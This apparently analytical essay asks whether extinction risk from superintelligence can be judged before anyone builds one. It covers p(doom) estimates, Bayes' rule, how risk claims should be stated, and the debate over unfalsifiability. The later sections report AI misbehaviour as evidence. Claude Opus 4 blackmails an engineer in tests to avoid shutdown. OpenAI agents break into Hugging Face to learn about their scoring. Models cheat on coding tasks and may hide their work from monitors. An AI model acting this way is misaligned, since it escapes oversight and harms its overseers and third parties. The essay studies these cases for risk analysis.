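# Whether the World Can Know in Advance if Building Superintelligence Would End It

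## The question, and why its answer may come too late

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. The leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a person can. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long worried about this risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to follow quickly once the companies succeed. They also expect that building it with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Other researchers think the risk is negligible, and some think nobody can put a meaningful number on it. Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, a term that also covers the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

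Experts often disagree about new technologies, and a trial usually settles the matter. A new drug, for example, goes to a few volunteers before it goes to a million patients. But the first trial of a superintelligence able to kill everyone would put the whole world at risk, so the dispute depends on what people can know, or reasonably believe, before anyone builds such a system.

### The dispute in autumn 2026

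Specialists had been having this argument for years before it reached the wider public on September 8, 2026. That day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend), agreed in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of the risk as ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about what might come once the technology began to improve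 itself.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Other well-known researchers then backed the warning. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had long expected AI to advance gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Published estimates spanned almost the whole scale. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reported that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Estimates also changed when they were repeated. Eight days after Hubinger's post, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction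 math* (2026) gave his "next decade" as "by 2030".

Geoffrey Irving had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and then as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On October 3, in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and wrote that human actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. He thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to cause this. The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination among agents, all close to what companies already train for.

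Irving says 50% because several of the most basic debates about AI remain open, not because he knows the odds as a gambler knows those of a coin toss. He claims no precision for the figure. He does not expect anyone to settle those debates until it is too late to change course, so he concludes that people must act while still uncertain and pause AI development now.

In an older essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of these estimates has a firm enough basis to justify a policy. Yet they too grant that by the time concrete evidence arrives, it may be too late. Irving and his critics share that premise, which needs a closer look.

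### Why waiting does not settle it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a way to hold forecasters to account. They must tie their forecasts to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

Suppose a pessimist says that superintelligence will kill everyone and an optimist says that it will not. If a company builds it and the pessimist is right, nobody survives to record the result. If the optimist is right, people find out only after the company has exposed everyone to the risk. If governments stop the work, as Irving would like, neither learns the answer for as long as the ban holds. The pessimist will credit the ban with saving the world, and the optimist will blame it for throwing away enormous benefits.

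In June 2026 Irving told Tom Reed, a host of the podcast 80,000 Hours, that present models supply some evidence in advance, so alignment researchers do not get "exactly one shot". But he worries that behaviour may change in kind somewhere between human level and superintelligence. No one has data from beyond that change. He pointed out that researchers in most fields can arrange to fail, learn and try again, but alignment researchers may not be able to.

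There may also be no agreed signal that superintelligence is about to be built. Irving told 80,000 Hours he expects that, perhaps a week before someone trains a superintelligence, people will still be arguing about how far off it is. If he is right, a government that resolves to act "once the danger is clear" has not committed to acting at any particular time.

### Degrees of belief, and how evidence moves them

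Someone who cannot wait for the answer has to work with a best guess, which is the answer or probability they would give if they had to give one now, however strong or weak its support. A person can have a best guess and still think its support is poor, as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, does. He told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction was "not unreasonable" and, as Harford reports, added in the same interview that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Scribner quotes him telling CNN a month earlier that people who offer such probabilities are giving their "gut feeling".

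A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. People in AI use p(doom) for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They often leave out the conditions, such as the time frame and who is assumed to build what.

Credences ought to move when evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, because the belief has one chance of being true for every four of being false. The prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Then:

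posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Say a car won't start, and its owner knows that the fault is in either the battery or the starter motor. The battery is new, so her credence that it is at fault is only 20%, or prior odds of 1 to 4. She switches on the headlights and they are dim. Suppose the headlights are dim in 90% of cars with a flat battery and in 10% of cars with a bad starter. The likelihood ratio is then 90/10, or 9. Multiplying her prior odds by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, a credence of about 69%.

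Her neighbour has seen many new batteries fail and started at even odds. The same dim headlights raise the neighbour's odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The two agree about what dim headlights mean, but the neighbour's odds are still four times hers. Evidence that two people interpret in the same way multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. It can bring them to practical agreement only if it is strong enough to outweigh both priors.

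For superintelligence, the evidence would have to be very strong. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand gives it odds of 1 to 999. To reach Hubinger's 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the sceptic would need evidence that is 111 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. To reach Irving's even odds, the sceptic would need evidence that is 999 times as likely.

The most familiar source of a prior is a reference class, a set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the probability of a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a car insurer, who looks at accidents among drivers in the same city and can narrow the set by age or type of car. Airlines have a century of flights to count. AI has never caused human extinction, and Shendruk observes that if it had, nobody would be alive to record it. It is a matter of judgement whether a looser class of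 past events can be used instead.

When there are no past frequencies to rely on, people predict from a world-model, a connected account of how the relevant part of the world works. The blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued from different world-models in a series of open letters that autumn. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reasons that each generation of language models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling argument that the climb will stop just short of human level. In a passage that Alexander quotes and answers, Pinker treats any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by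 AI between one in five and one in three, and remains sceptical himself.

People's world-models shape not only their priors but also how much weight they give a piece of evidence. The car owner and her neighbour had less trouble with this. Irving told 80,000 Hours that around 2018 he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving distrusted that extrapolation, and his later experience at DeepMind did not reassure him. A model called Sparrow had learned not to say racist things when answering factual questions, but when the team then trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

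Both kinds of thinker can watch the same model behave well today and draw different conclusions. To use invented figures, someone who trusts the extrapolation might say that such good behaviour has a 90% chance of appearing if the eventual superintelligence will be safe and a 10% chance if it will not, a likelihood ratio of 9. Someone who expects a break near human level might say 90% and 80%, a ratio of 1.125, because a weak model would behave well in either case. If both start from even odds that superintelligence will be safe, the first ends at 90% and the second at 53%.

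Bayes' rule also shows how little we would learn from waiting if the outcome were good. Suppose a company builds superintelligence and the period each forecaster had in mind passes without extinction. The fair way to compare two forecasters is by the probability each gave to what happened. The table compares a sceptic at 0.1% with three more worried people, at 10% (the low end of Hubinger's estimate), 50% (Irving's estimate) and 95% (the minimum Shendruk lists for Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

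| Worried forecaster's credence in extinction | Likelihood ratio against the sceptic if everyone survives | Likelihood ratio against the sceptic if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 500 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 950 |

If humanity survived, an onlooker who had trusted Hubinger's figure and the sceptic's equally would still give Hubinger's a 47% chance of being right. In the same comparison, Irving's would keep 33%. Only the near-certain prediction would lose most of its credibility, falling to about 5%. Extinction would be strong evidence for any of these three figures over the sceptic's, but nobody would be left to use it.

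### Three questions that people run together

In the autumn of 2026, people constantly switched between three questions: whether anyone can verify the outcome before building the system, how to reason about the outcome if nobody can, and how much support a claim needs before governments or companies may act on it. Answering any one of them leaves the other two open.

Nobody can validate the insiders' warnings in advance, but a reader can appraise them by asking what account of AI Hubinger's 10% rests on, what else that account predicts, and whether those other predictions have come true. Axios overlooked this when it called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Shendruk makes a similar mistake. She is right that p(doom) is not a measurement, but she calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and concludes that the prediction is meaningless. A doctor's suspicion before the test results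 come back is also a hunch, and some doctors' suspicions are much more reliable than others'.

Irving's own argument has a similar gap. He says that verification will not settle the debates and that reasoning gives even odds, but neither claim implies that the world should pause AI development now. To reach that conclusion, he also needs a view of what the world would lose by pausing and how strong the case for a pause has to be. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that those who would restrict other people's freedom must justify the estimate they rely on, and an admittedly imprecise 50% does not meet that standard.

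The mathematician Timothy Gowers separated the questions more clearly than most. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety. He did not share its founder's degree of alarm and did not know how worried to be, but he joined because the stakes were so high. He reckoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive.

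So a person can have a reason to act without having a settled credence. But Gowers only had to decide whether to join an advisory panel, which would take some of his evenings and lose him little else if the danger turned out to be imaginary. An international treaty to slow AI development, which he says would probably do far more for safety, would mean much greater losses if the danger were imaginary. The 0.1% in his calculation is itself a best guess.

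## Stating the claim precisely enough for evidence to bear on it

Gowers was counting deaths, so his calculation needed the probability that everyone dies. People who quote a p(doom) often mean something broader and rarely say what. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven such figures and notes that "doom" variously means extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. We can't tell whether two people on that list disagree until both say which event they mean, what has to happen first, by what date, and what they are comparing it with.

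### The event and its cause

Surveys of AI risk define catastrophe very differently. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion of damage could count as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked forecasters about the death of more than a tenth of the world's people, or over 800 million. Humanity could survive either event, so we can learn little about the chance of extinction from a high probability of one.

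A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for a single probability covering both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Disempowerment means that AI systems, rather than people, control what happens, and they might take control while leaving most people alive. In a small online poll, *quick polls on agi doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count that outcome as doom. A respondent in that majority who gave extinction a 2% chance and disempowerment without extinction a 30% chance would answer the researchers' survey with 32% but report a p(doom) of 2%.

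Some of these events imply others, which limits the probabilities a person can consistently give them. If everyone dies within five years, more than a tenth of humanity has died in that time, so nobody should give the first a higher probability than the second. Disempowerment can have a higher probability than either, because it might kill hardly anyone.

The cause needs defining too. Some of the institute's forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the non-AI dangers as large and separate. The two groups could agree on how likely terrorists were to release a virus that an AI had helped them design, and still give different probabilities for an "AI catastrophe" because they classified it differently.

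### The condition and the deadline

Bensinger and colleagues' prediction of extinction is conditional on companies building superintelligence. Someone could accept it and still think extinction unlikely, because she expects governments to stop the work. If only superintelligence could cause extinction by AI, the two estimates are related like this:

chance of extinction by AI = chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance of extinction if they do

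Say she puts the chance of extinction by AI this century at 10%, and the chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century at 40%. If only superintelligence could cause that extinction, her estimate of the chance of extinction given that someone builds it is 10/40, or 25%. If she thinks weaker AI would have a 2% chance of causing extinction in a century when nobody builds superintelligence, she has to subtract 1.2 percentage points (2% of the remaining 60%) from the 10% first. That leaves 8.8 points and a conditional estimate of 22%.

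A colleague might also say 10% but be 90% sure that someone will build superintelligence, which makes his conditional estimate about 11%. The two have the same p(doom), yet she thinks building superintelligence is more than twice as dangerous as he does. A government deciding whether to allow it needs the conditional figure, while the unconditional one is more useful for personal decisions such as whether to save for retirement. If a treaty cut her chance of construction from 40% to 4%, her p(doom) would fall from 10% to 1%, but she would still think building superintelligence was as dangerous as before.

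The condition also needs a test, or people will argue about whether it has been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a milestone short of superintelligence. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a 50% chance that, if they do agree, it will be by 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Anyone who accepts that figure, and thinks only AI at least this capable could kill everyone, cannot also believe there is a 50% chance of extinction by AI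 before 2050.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI. Even people who work at the same organisation and look at the same data reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

The deadline can change a figure as much as the condition does. If a 10% risk over the next decade comes from a constant yearly risk, that risk is about 1.05% a year and adds up to about 54% by 2100. If it all comes from the first training of a superintelligence, and that happens within the decade, the total by 2100 is still 10%. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) separates these two kinds of risk for this reason. A forecast without a deadline can't be converted into a yearly risk. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff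 · p(doom)* converts several forecasts into yearly risks to compare them with the safety limit for a dam, but AI researchers' 10% could not be converted because that survey had set no date.

### A panel with most of its terms fixed

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a group of AI experts, proven forecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panellists considered a catastrophe caused directly by AI. To count, it had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They estimated the probability for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030 and for a world of rapid progress. The experts' median answers were:

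| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A journalist could truthfully quote this panel as putting the risk at 0.08% or at 10%, which is 125 times as high. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is 12.5-fold.

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey involving the same institute, describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in much more detail. In its slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In its rapid one, no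 freelance programmer can outperform AI, and AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay for the same time. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not businesses have adopted it.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the panel's "slow" scenario assumes a great deal of progress and that panellists could not choose stagnation. One of the survey's authors replied that panellists choose whichever scenario matches best, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The same critic found a worse problem in the first wave. Forecasters had predicted what share of panellists would eventually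 choose each scenario, and the institute had reported those shares as probabilities. These are different, because someone who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and someone who thinks 23% is only the most likely share would both answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording.

Neither row of the table gives the risk if someone builds superintelligence. The condition covers progress only up to 2030, and a world where progress was slow until then could still build superintelligence in 2060. The table also doesn't show what would happen if governments deliberately slowed AI down. One panellist may imagine that progress was slow because engineers ran out of ideas, while another may imagine that regulators stepped in. The world with regulators probably has better safeguards.

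### Why nobody can confirm a permanent loss

The phrase "permanent loss" in the definition of existential catastrophe creates another difficulty. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, imagines someone trying to calculate the probability of such a catastrophe by simulating many possible futures. They need a rule that labels each future as doom or not after a finite amount of simulated time. But a loss is permanent only if humanity never recovers after some date, and "never" extends past any such cutoff.

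The proof compares two futures that are identical for the first thousand years, during which AI systems hold all the power. In the first, people begin a lasting recovery the year after, and in the second they never recover. A rule that uses only those thousand years must give both futures the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. A rule that uses the first million years fails in the same way when the two futures don't differ until later.

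A programmer can make the rule more accurate by adding detail about which hopeless-looking situations people eventually escape. The essay argues that each halving of the error takes about one more binary digit of detail, and that neither computation nor data can supply these digits. Forecasters have to supply them from their own view of the world. Two people who both say "permanent loss" may therefore be estimating different events. (The essay also argues that evidence cannot decide between rival views of AI, but that is a separate claim.)

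I would not go as far as the essay, because there can be evidence for a claim that is impossible to confirm. A doctor who sees a severed spinal cord can reasonably call the paralysis permanent without following the patient forever. But no panel could confirm that a loss was permanent, so forecasters who want an event they can score have to choose a substitute, such as people being unable to overrule AI systems for a hundred years, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

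Plain extinction mostly avoids this problem. The statement "no human being is alive on December 31, 2100" is true or false on that day, even if nobody is left to check. Without a date, a finite record could confirm extinction but never rule it out, because the survivors might still die out later. If extinction also has to be irreversible, no finite record could confirm it either, since a machine might one day grow new people from stored embryos. Forecasters can avoid both difficulties by naming a date and saying who counts as human.

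### Compared with what?

The comparison case is easy to define for an asteroid, because astronomers can use its orbit to work out the chance that it will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes. Suppose an asteroid is large enough to kill everyone, and the chance of impact is 100% without a deflection mission and 1% with one. A minister who saw only the 1% and cancelled the mission as unnecessary would make the impact certain.

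AI has no natural equivalent of leaving the asteroid alone, because if people do nothing, nobody builds the AI and it poses no risk. It would also be unrealistic to assume that companies will make AI more capable without making it any safer. A coding assistant that ignores instructions or deletes its customers' files will not sell, so developers make their systems controllable as part of making products. Climate scientists, by contrast, can sensibly model a future without climate policy, because a power company gains almost nothing from cutting its own emissions unless somebody pays or forces it to.

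Commercial pressure does not address every danger, though, because customers will notice an assistant that disobeys them but not one that behaves well only while it lacks the power to do otherwise. Forecasters can at least ask what companies would do about the second kind of assistant if no law required them to act.

Survey designers have tried to specify the comparison case in a few words. MIT's experts assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event whose organisers added the word "unimpeded" to a question researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. But the audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for more than two years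 between the two surveys, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the added word.

Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how AI's trajectory would change under different strategies. This largely avoids the baseline problem, because forecasters can compare two specific policies without imagining a world that has no safety work. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction by 2050 at 12% if present rules continue and at 7% if governments adopt a particular treaty. She estimates that the treaty would lower the risk by five percentage points, without having to say how dangerous AI would be "by itself".

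### One p(doom), rewritten

Among the entries in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is "Geoffrey Hinton: 10-20%". Here is one claim that somebody might mean by a figure like that, using 15% as the middle of the range and inventing the rest:

> Suppose that by the end of 2040 a company trains an AI that outperforms the best human specialists on at least 90% of the intellectual tasks in every profession. Suppose also that the company uses the training methods and safeguards that leading companies had in December 2026. The probability that AI systems then kill everyone within ten years is 15%. If governments instead prevented anyone from training such a system during those ten years, the probability that AI systems would kill everyone in that time would be 1%.

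Hinton may mean something different. If his range is unconditional and he thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will build such a system, the conditional range would be about 17% to 33%. If the range is already conditional but half of the "doom" it covers is disempowerment that people survive, the range for extinction would be 5% to 10%.

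## What evidence gathered beforehand can and cannot show

Anyone judging a claim about superintelligence has only seen weaker systems. They can find out how today's models behave, which accidents have happened and how well the safeguards worked. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that almost none of this bears on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, a problem it calls evidential screening.

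### Why quiet years may change nothing

Under a doom model of AI, no system causes a catastrophe until one is strong enough to defeat humanity, and that system kills everyone. Under a safe model, no system ever causes a catastrophe. Both models predict that the years before superintelligence will pass without disaster, so a disaster-free year in that period is equally probable under each. Its likelihood ratio is 1, which means it doesn't favor either model.

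Now give someone prior odds of 1 to 9 on the doom model, a credence of 10%. After a quiet year she multiplies her odds by 1 and is still at 10%. After twenty quiet years she is still at 10%, and the essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the prior. This sounds wrong because a long safe record is usually reassuring. But a record reassures only if the danger, were it real, would probably have spoiled it. A landlord whose building has never caught fire has learned nothing about whether the sprinklers work. (That nobody could be here to record a past extinction is a separate difficulty, which Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues does not bias estimates from the historical record.)

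Asteroids are different, although no one has ever watched a very large one hit the Earth. According to the essay, astronomers keep collecting data on orbits and agree on what those data mean. Small impacts also help them estimate how often large ones happen. Suppose, using invented round figures, that an object ten metres wide hits every ten years, and that objects ten times as wide hit a hundred times less often. An object ten kilometres wide would then hit about once in ten million years. If astronomers discovered that small objects were hitting twice as often as they had thought, they would double their estimate for large ones too. They would be assuming that the pattern continues up to the largest sizes, but they can check it against craters and telescope counts at many sizes in between.

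AI systems fail in small ways all the time, but nobody has found a pattern linking those failures to extinction. A tenfold rise in reports of chatbots giving bad advice might mean that the models have got worse, or that ten times as many people are using them. Pessimists and optimists also don't agree that an AI takeover would be a larger version of the same kind of failure.

Averaging over many models does not solve this if people start with very different weights. The essay compares a worldview to a programming language, in which an ideal reasoner gives shorter explanations a higher prior. An account in which AI deceives its makers may be short in one language and long in another. Suppose the high-risk accounts together imply an 80% chance of doom and the low-risk accounts 2%. Someone who gives the high-risk accounts 90% of the weight arrives at 72%, while someone who gives them 10% arrives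 at about 10%. Neither has a reason to change the weights after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.

A credence does change when the two models give an observation different probabilities. Suppose the probability that by 2030 AI agents will have repeatedly hidden their work from the people monitoring them is 0.6 under the doom model and 0.3 under the safe one. If this happens, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the woman who started at odds of 1 to 9 moves to 2 to 9, or 18%. If it hasn't happened by 2030, the ratio is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and she drops to about 6%.

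That is some information, but not much. She would need seven such signs, all independent, to get from 10% to more than 90%. Signs that all come from one company's training mistake are not independent, so she should count them as little more than one.

### How one event can move two people in opposite directions

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out about the scoring.

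One reader, who had put the chance of doom at 10%, sees a company fail to control its own systems. She thinks such an incident had a 60% chance of happening by now if control is going to fail for good, and a 20% chance if it is not. This gives a likelihood ratio of 3, so she raises her estimate of doom to 25%.

Another reader also started at 10%. He thinks the most dangerous futures are those in which nothing visibly goes wrong until it is too late, and that an early public failure frightens companies and governments into taking precautions. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". He gives such an incident a 20% chance if the world is heading for doom and a 40% chance if it is heading for safety. His ratio is one half, so he lowers his estimate to about 5%. The two readers agreed in June and both followed Bayes' rule, but after learning the same fact, she thinks doom is almost five times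 as likely as he does.

The same evidence can raise one person's estimate of the risk and lower another's, which *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls differential screening. In its example, a new model discovers a great many unknown software flaws, which could show that capabilities are advancing faster than control or could be the warning that leads to regulation. The essay treats the gap between the two people's estimates as a random walk, in which some observations narrow the gap and others widen it.

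Suppose one person starts at odds of 8 to 1 and another at 1 to 8, a 64-fold difference, and each observation either halves or doubles that difference. If every observation halves it, they agree after six. If 40% of observations double it, they need 30 on average, and if 49% do, they need 300. If more than half double it, they may never agree.

Still, the two readers of the July incident can settle part of their disagreement without waiting for 300 more incidents. One of them lowered his estimate of the risk because he expects companies and governments to respond. The two can write down what would count as a serious response and by when. If the date passes and the safeguards are no better, he no longer has that reason for his lower estimate, though they may still disagree about what the break-in revealed about the agents.

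### Where the screening argument stops

The essay does not prove that evidence about AI is screened off, though it is written as if it did. Its mathematical appendix defines evidence as screened if the likelihood ratio between two groups of models stays within a narrow band around 1, and the theorems describe what follows when that condition holds. Whether it holds for AI depends on which models people actually believe.

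The doom model above had a ratio of exactly 1 because I built it to include no trouble before the end. A small change to that assumption breaks the result. Suppose that under a different doom model, badly aligned systems have a 5% chance each year of causing an unmistakable disaster short of extinction, and that under the safe model the chance is zero. Each quiet year then has a ratio of 0.95. That is close to 1, but the ratios multiply, so ten quiet years lower a person's probability for the doom model from 10% to about 6%, and twenty lower it to below 4%.

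Few people hold a doom model as bare as the first one. Most who expect doom have reasons, such as a view about how training shapes an AI's goals or about whether safety methods keep working as models improve. Those views have implications for current models, so two people may agree about the past year's AI news and still expect different results from next month's experiment.

Revising the doom model after it fails can make the ratio 1, but it doesn't justify a return to 10% under Bayes' rule. If the sign that had a probability of 0.6 does not appear, a believer might say that a really dangerous AI would never have shown it. But her 10% before 2030 already included that possibility, since it was made up of 6% for doom with the sign and 4% for doom without it. Her 90% for safety was made up of 27% with the sign and 63% without. When no sign appears, she can't transfer the probability she gave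 to doom with the sign to doom without it. Only the 4% and the 63% remain, and 4 out of 67 is the same 6% as before.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree on precursors, events that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. They would also have to agree beforehand whether seeing the event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk, because otherwise they will repeat the argument about the July incident. If they agree that the precursor is certain to occur if doom is coming and has only a 10% chance of occurring otherwise, seeing it would multiply everyone's odds of doom by 10. Someone who had put the probability of doom at 10% would then put it at 53%.

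The precursor also has to come early enough to be useful. If an AI would acquire its illicit computers a week before using them to kill everyone, then the fact that it has none today is very weak evidence that it won't, and people would have at most a week to act once it did acquire them.

### Is the doom case unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, think the doom case has failed this kind of scrutiny. Their paper *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it would be unreasonable to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence. But the book's thesis is about what present training methods produce, and those methods have already produced many models, so a theory that supports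 the thesis should make testable predictions about them. They find that the book's theory makes none, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in tests, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler. They say we should expect such behaviour if AIs have alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are recognisably human, and that the models rarely behave this way. Millions of people use these models every day, often in situations the training data never covered, and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

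Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train a chatbot until it sounds friendly. The Mechanize founders compare this doubt to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They accept that she might, but say nobody would believe it without a specific reason.

I think the comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague because we have long experience with colleagues, including many who could have poisoned an office and did not, but we have no such experience with AI systems that could kill everyone.

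The Mechanize founders' complaint is also in tension with itself. They say that the theory makes no testable predictions, but also that it would "most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill us, which we rarely see. If it does predict that, it is testable and doing badly. If it does not, the models' everyday good behaviour is no evidence against it. Their objection about hindsight still stands. By the founders' account, Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models or how easily companies would get such capable ones to behave in a friendly way, and then said that their theory had been compatible with this all along. Claiming compatibility afterwards has a drawback, as the 4% and 63% showed.

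S.K.'s most important reply to the critics, in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, is that no existing model could survive without humans or take over the world, so a model that tried to would gain nothing. We should therefore expect good behaviour today whether or not the model would turn against us later. Similarly, METR's best guess in October 2026 was that Anthropic's current models pose little catastrophic risk, mainly because their capabilities are limited.

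S.K. also disputes that the bad behaviour is merely human, citing a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals. But S.K. doesn't think this matters much, because a superintelligence with human drives could still do what the Nazis did.

An admirer reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter makes a different defence. The commenter says some arguments about risk have to be logical because the behaviour they concern won't appear until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might too. The commenter adds that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial.

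A logical argument can reveal a danger nobody has observed, but it can't by itself show how probable that danger is. An argument that an AI could deceive its trainers gives us a reason to look for deception, but putting the probability of deception at a figure like 95% requires further support for every step from "could" to "will".

It also matters whom a prediction is supposed to refute. Someone who said twenty years ago that AI would become general and powerful took a real risk against people who thought it impossible, and has done well. The same prediction does nothing to separate her from a person who expected powerful AI and expected it to be safe. On the evidence so far those two may be level, and in that case the optimist's theory is just as untested as hers. The Mechanize founders are entitled to object to near-certainty of doom, but the same objection applies to near-certainty of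 safety. (Yudkowsky's defenders add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, as when a grandmaster plays a beginner.)

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls hearing a worried person say, in effect, that experiments could make him more concerned but only pure reasoning could reassure him. As Carlsmith says, this is "not how it works". If blackmail in a test raises the probability of doom, then its absence has to lower that probability, even if only slightly. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in the same test.

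### From tested systems to stronger ones

In experiments, models from Anthropic and other companies faced fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has never done so in these tests.

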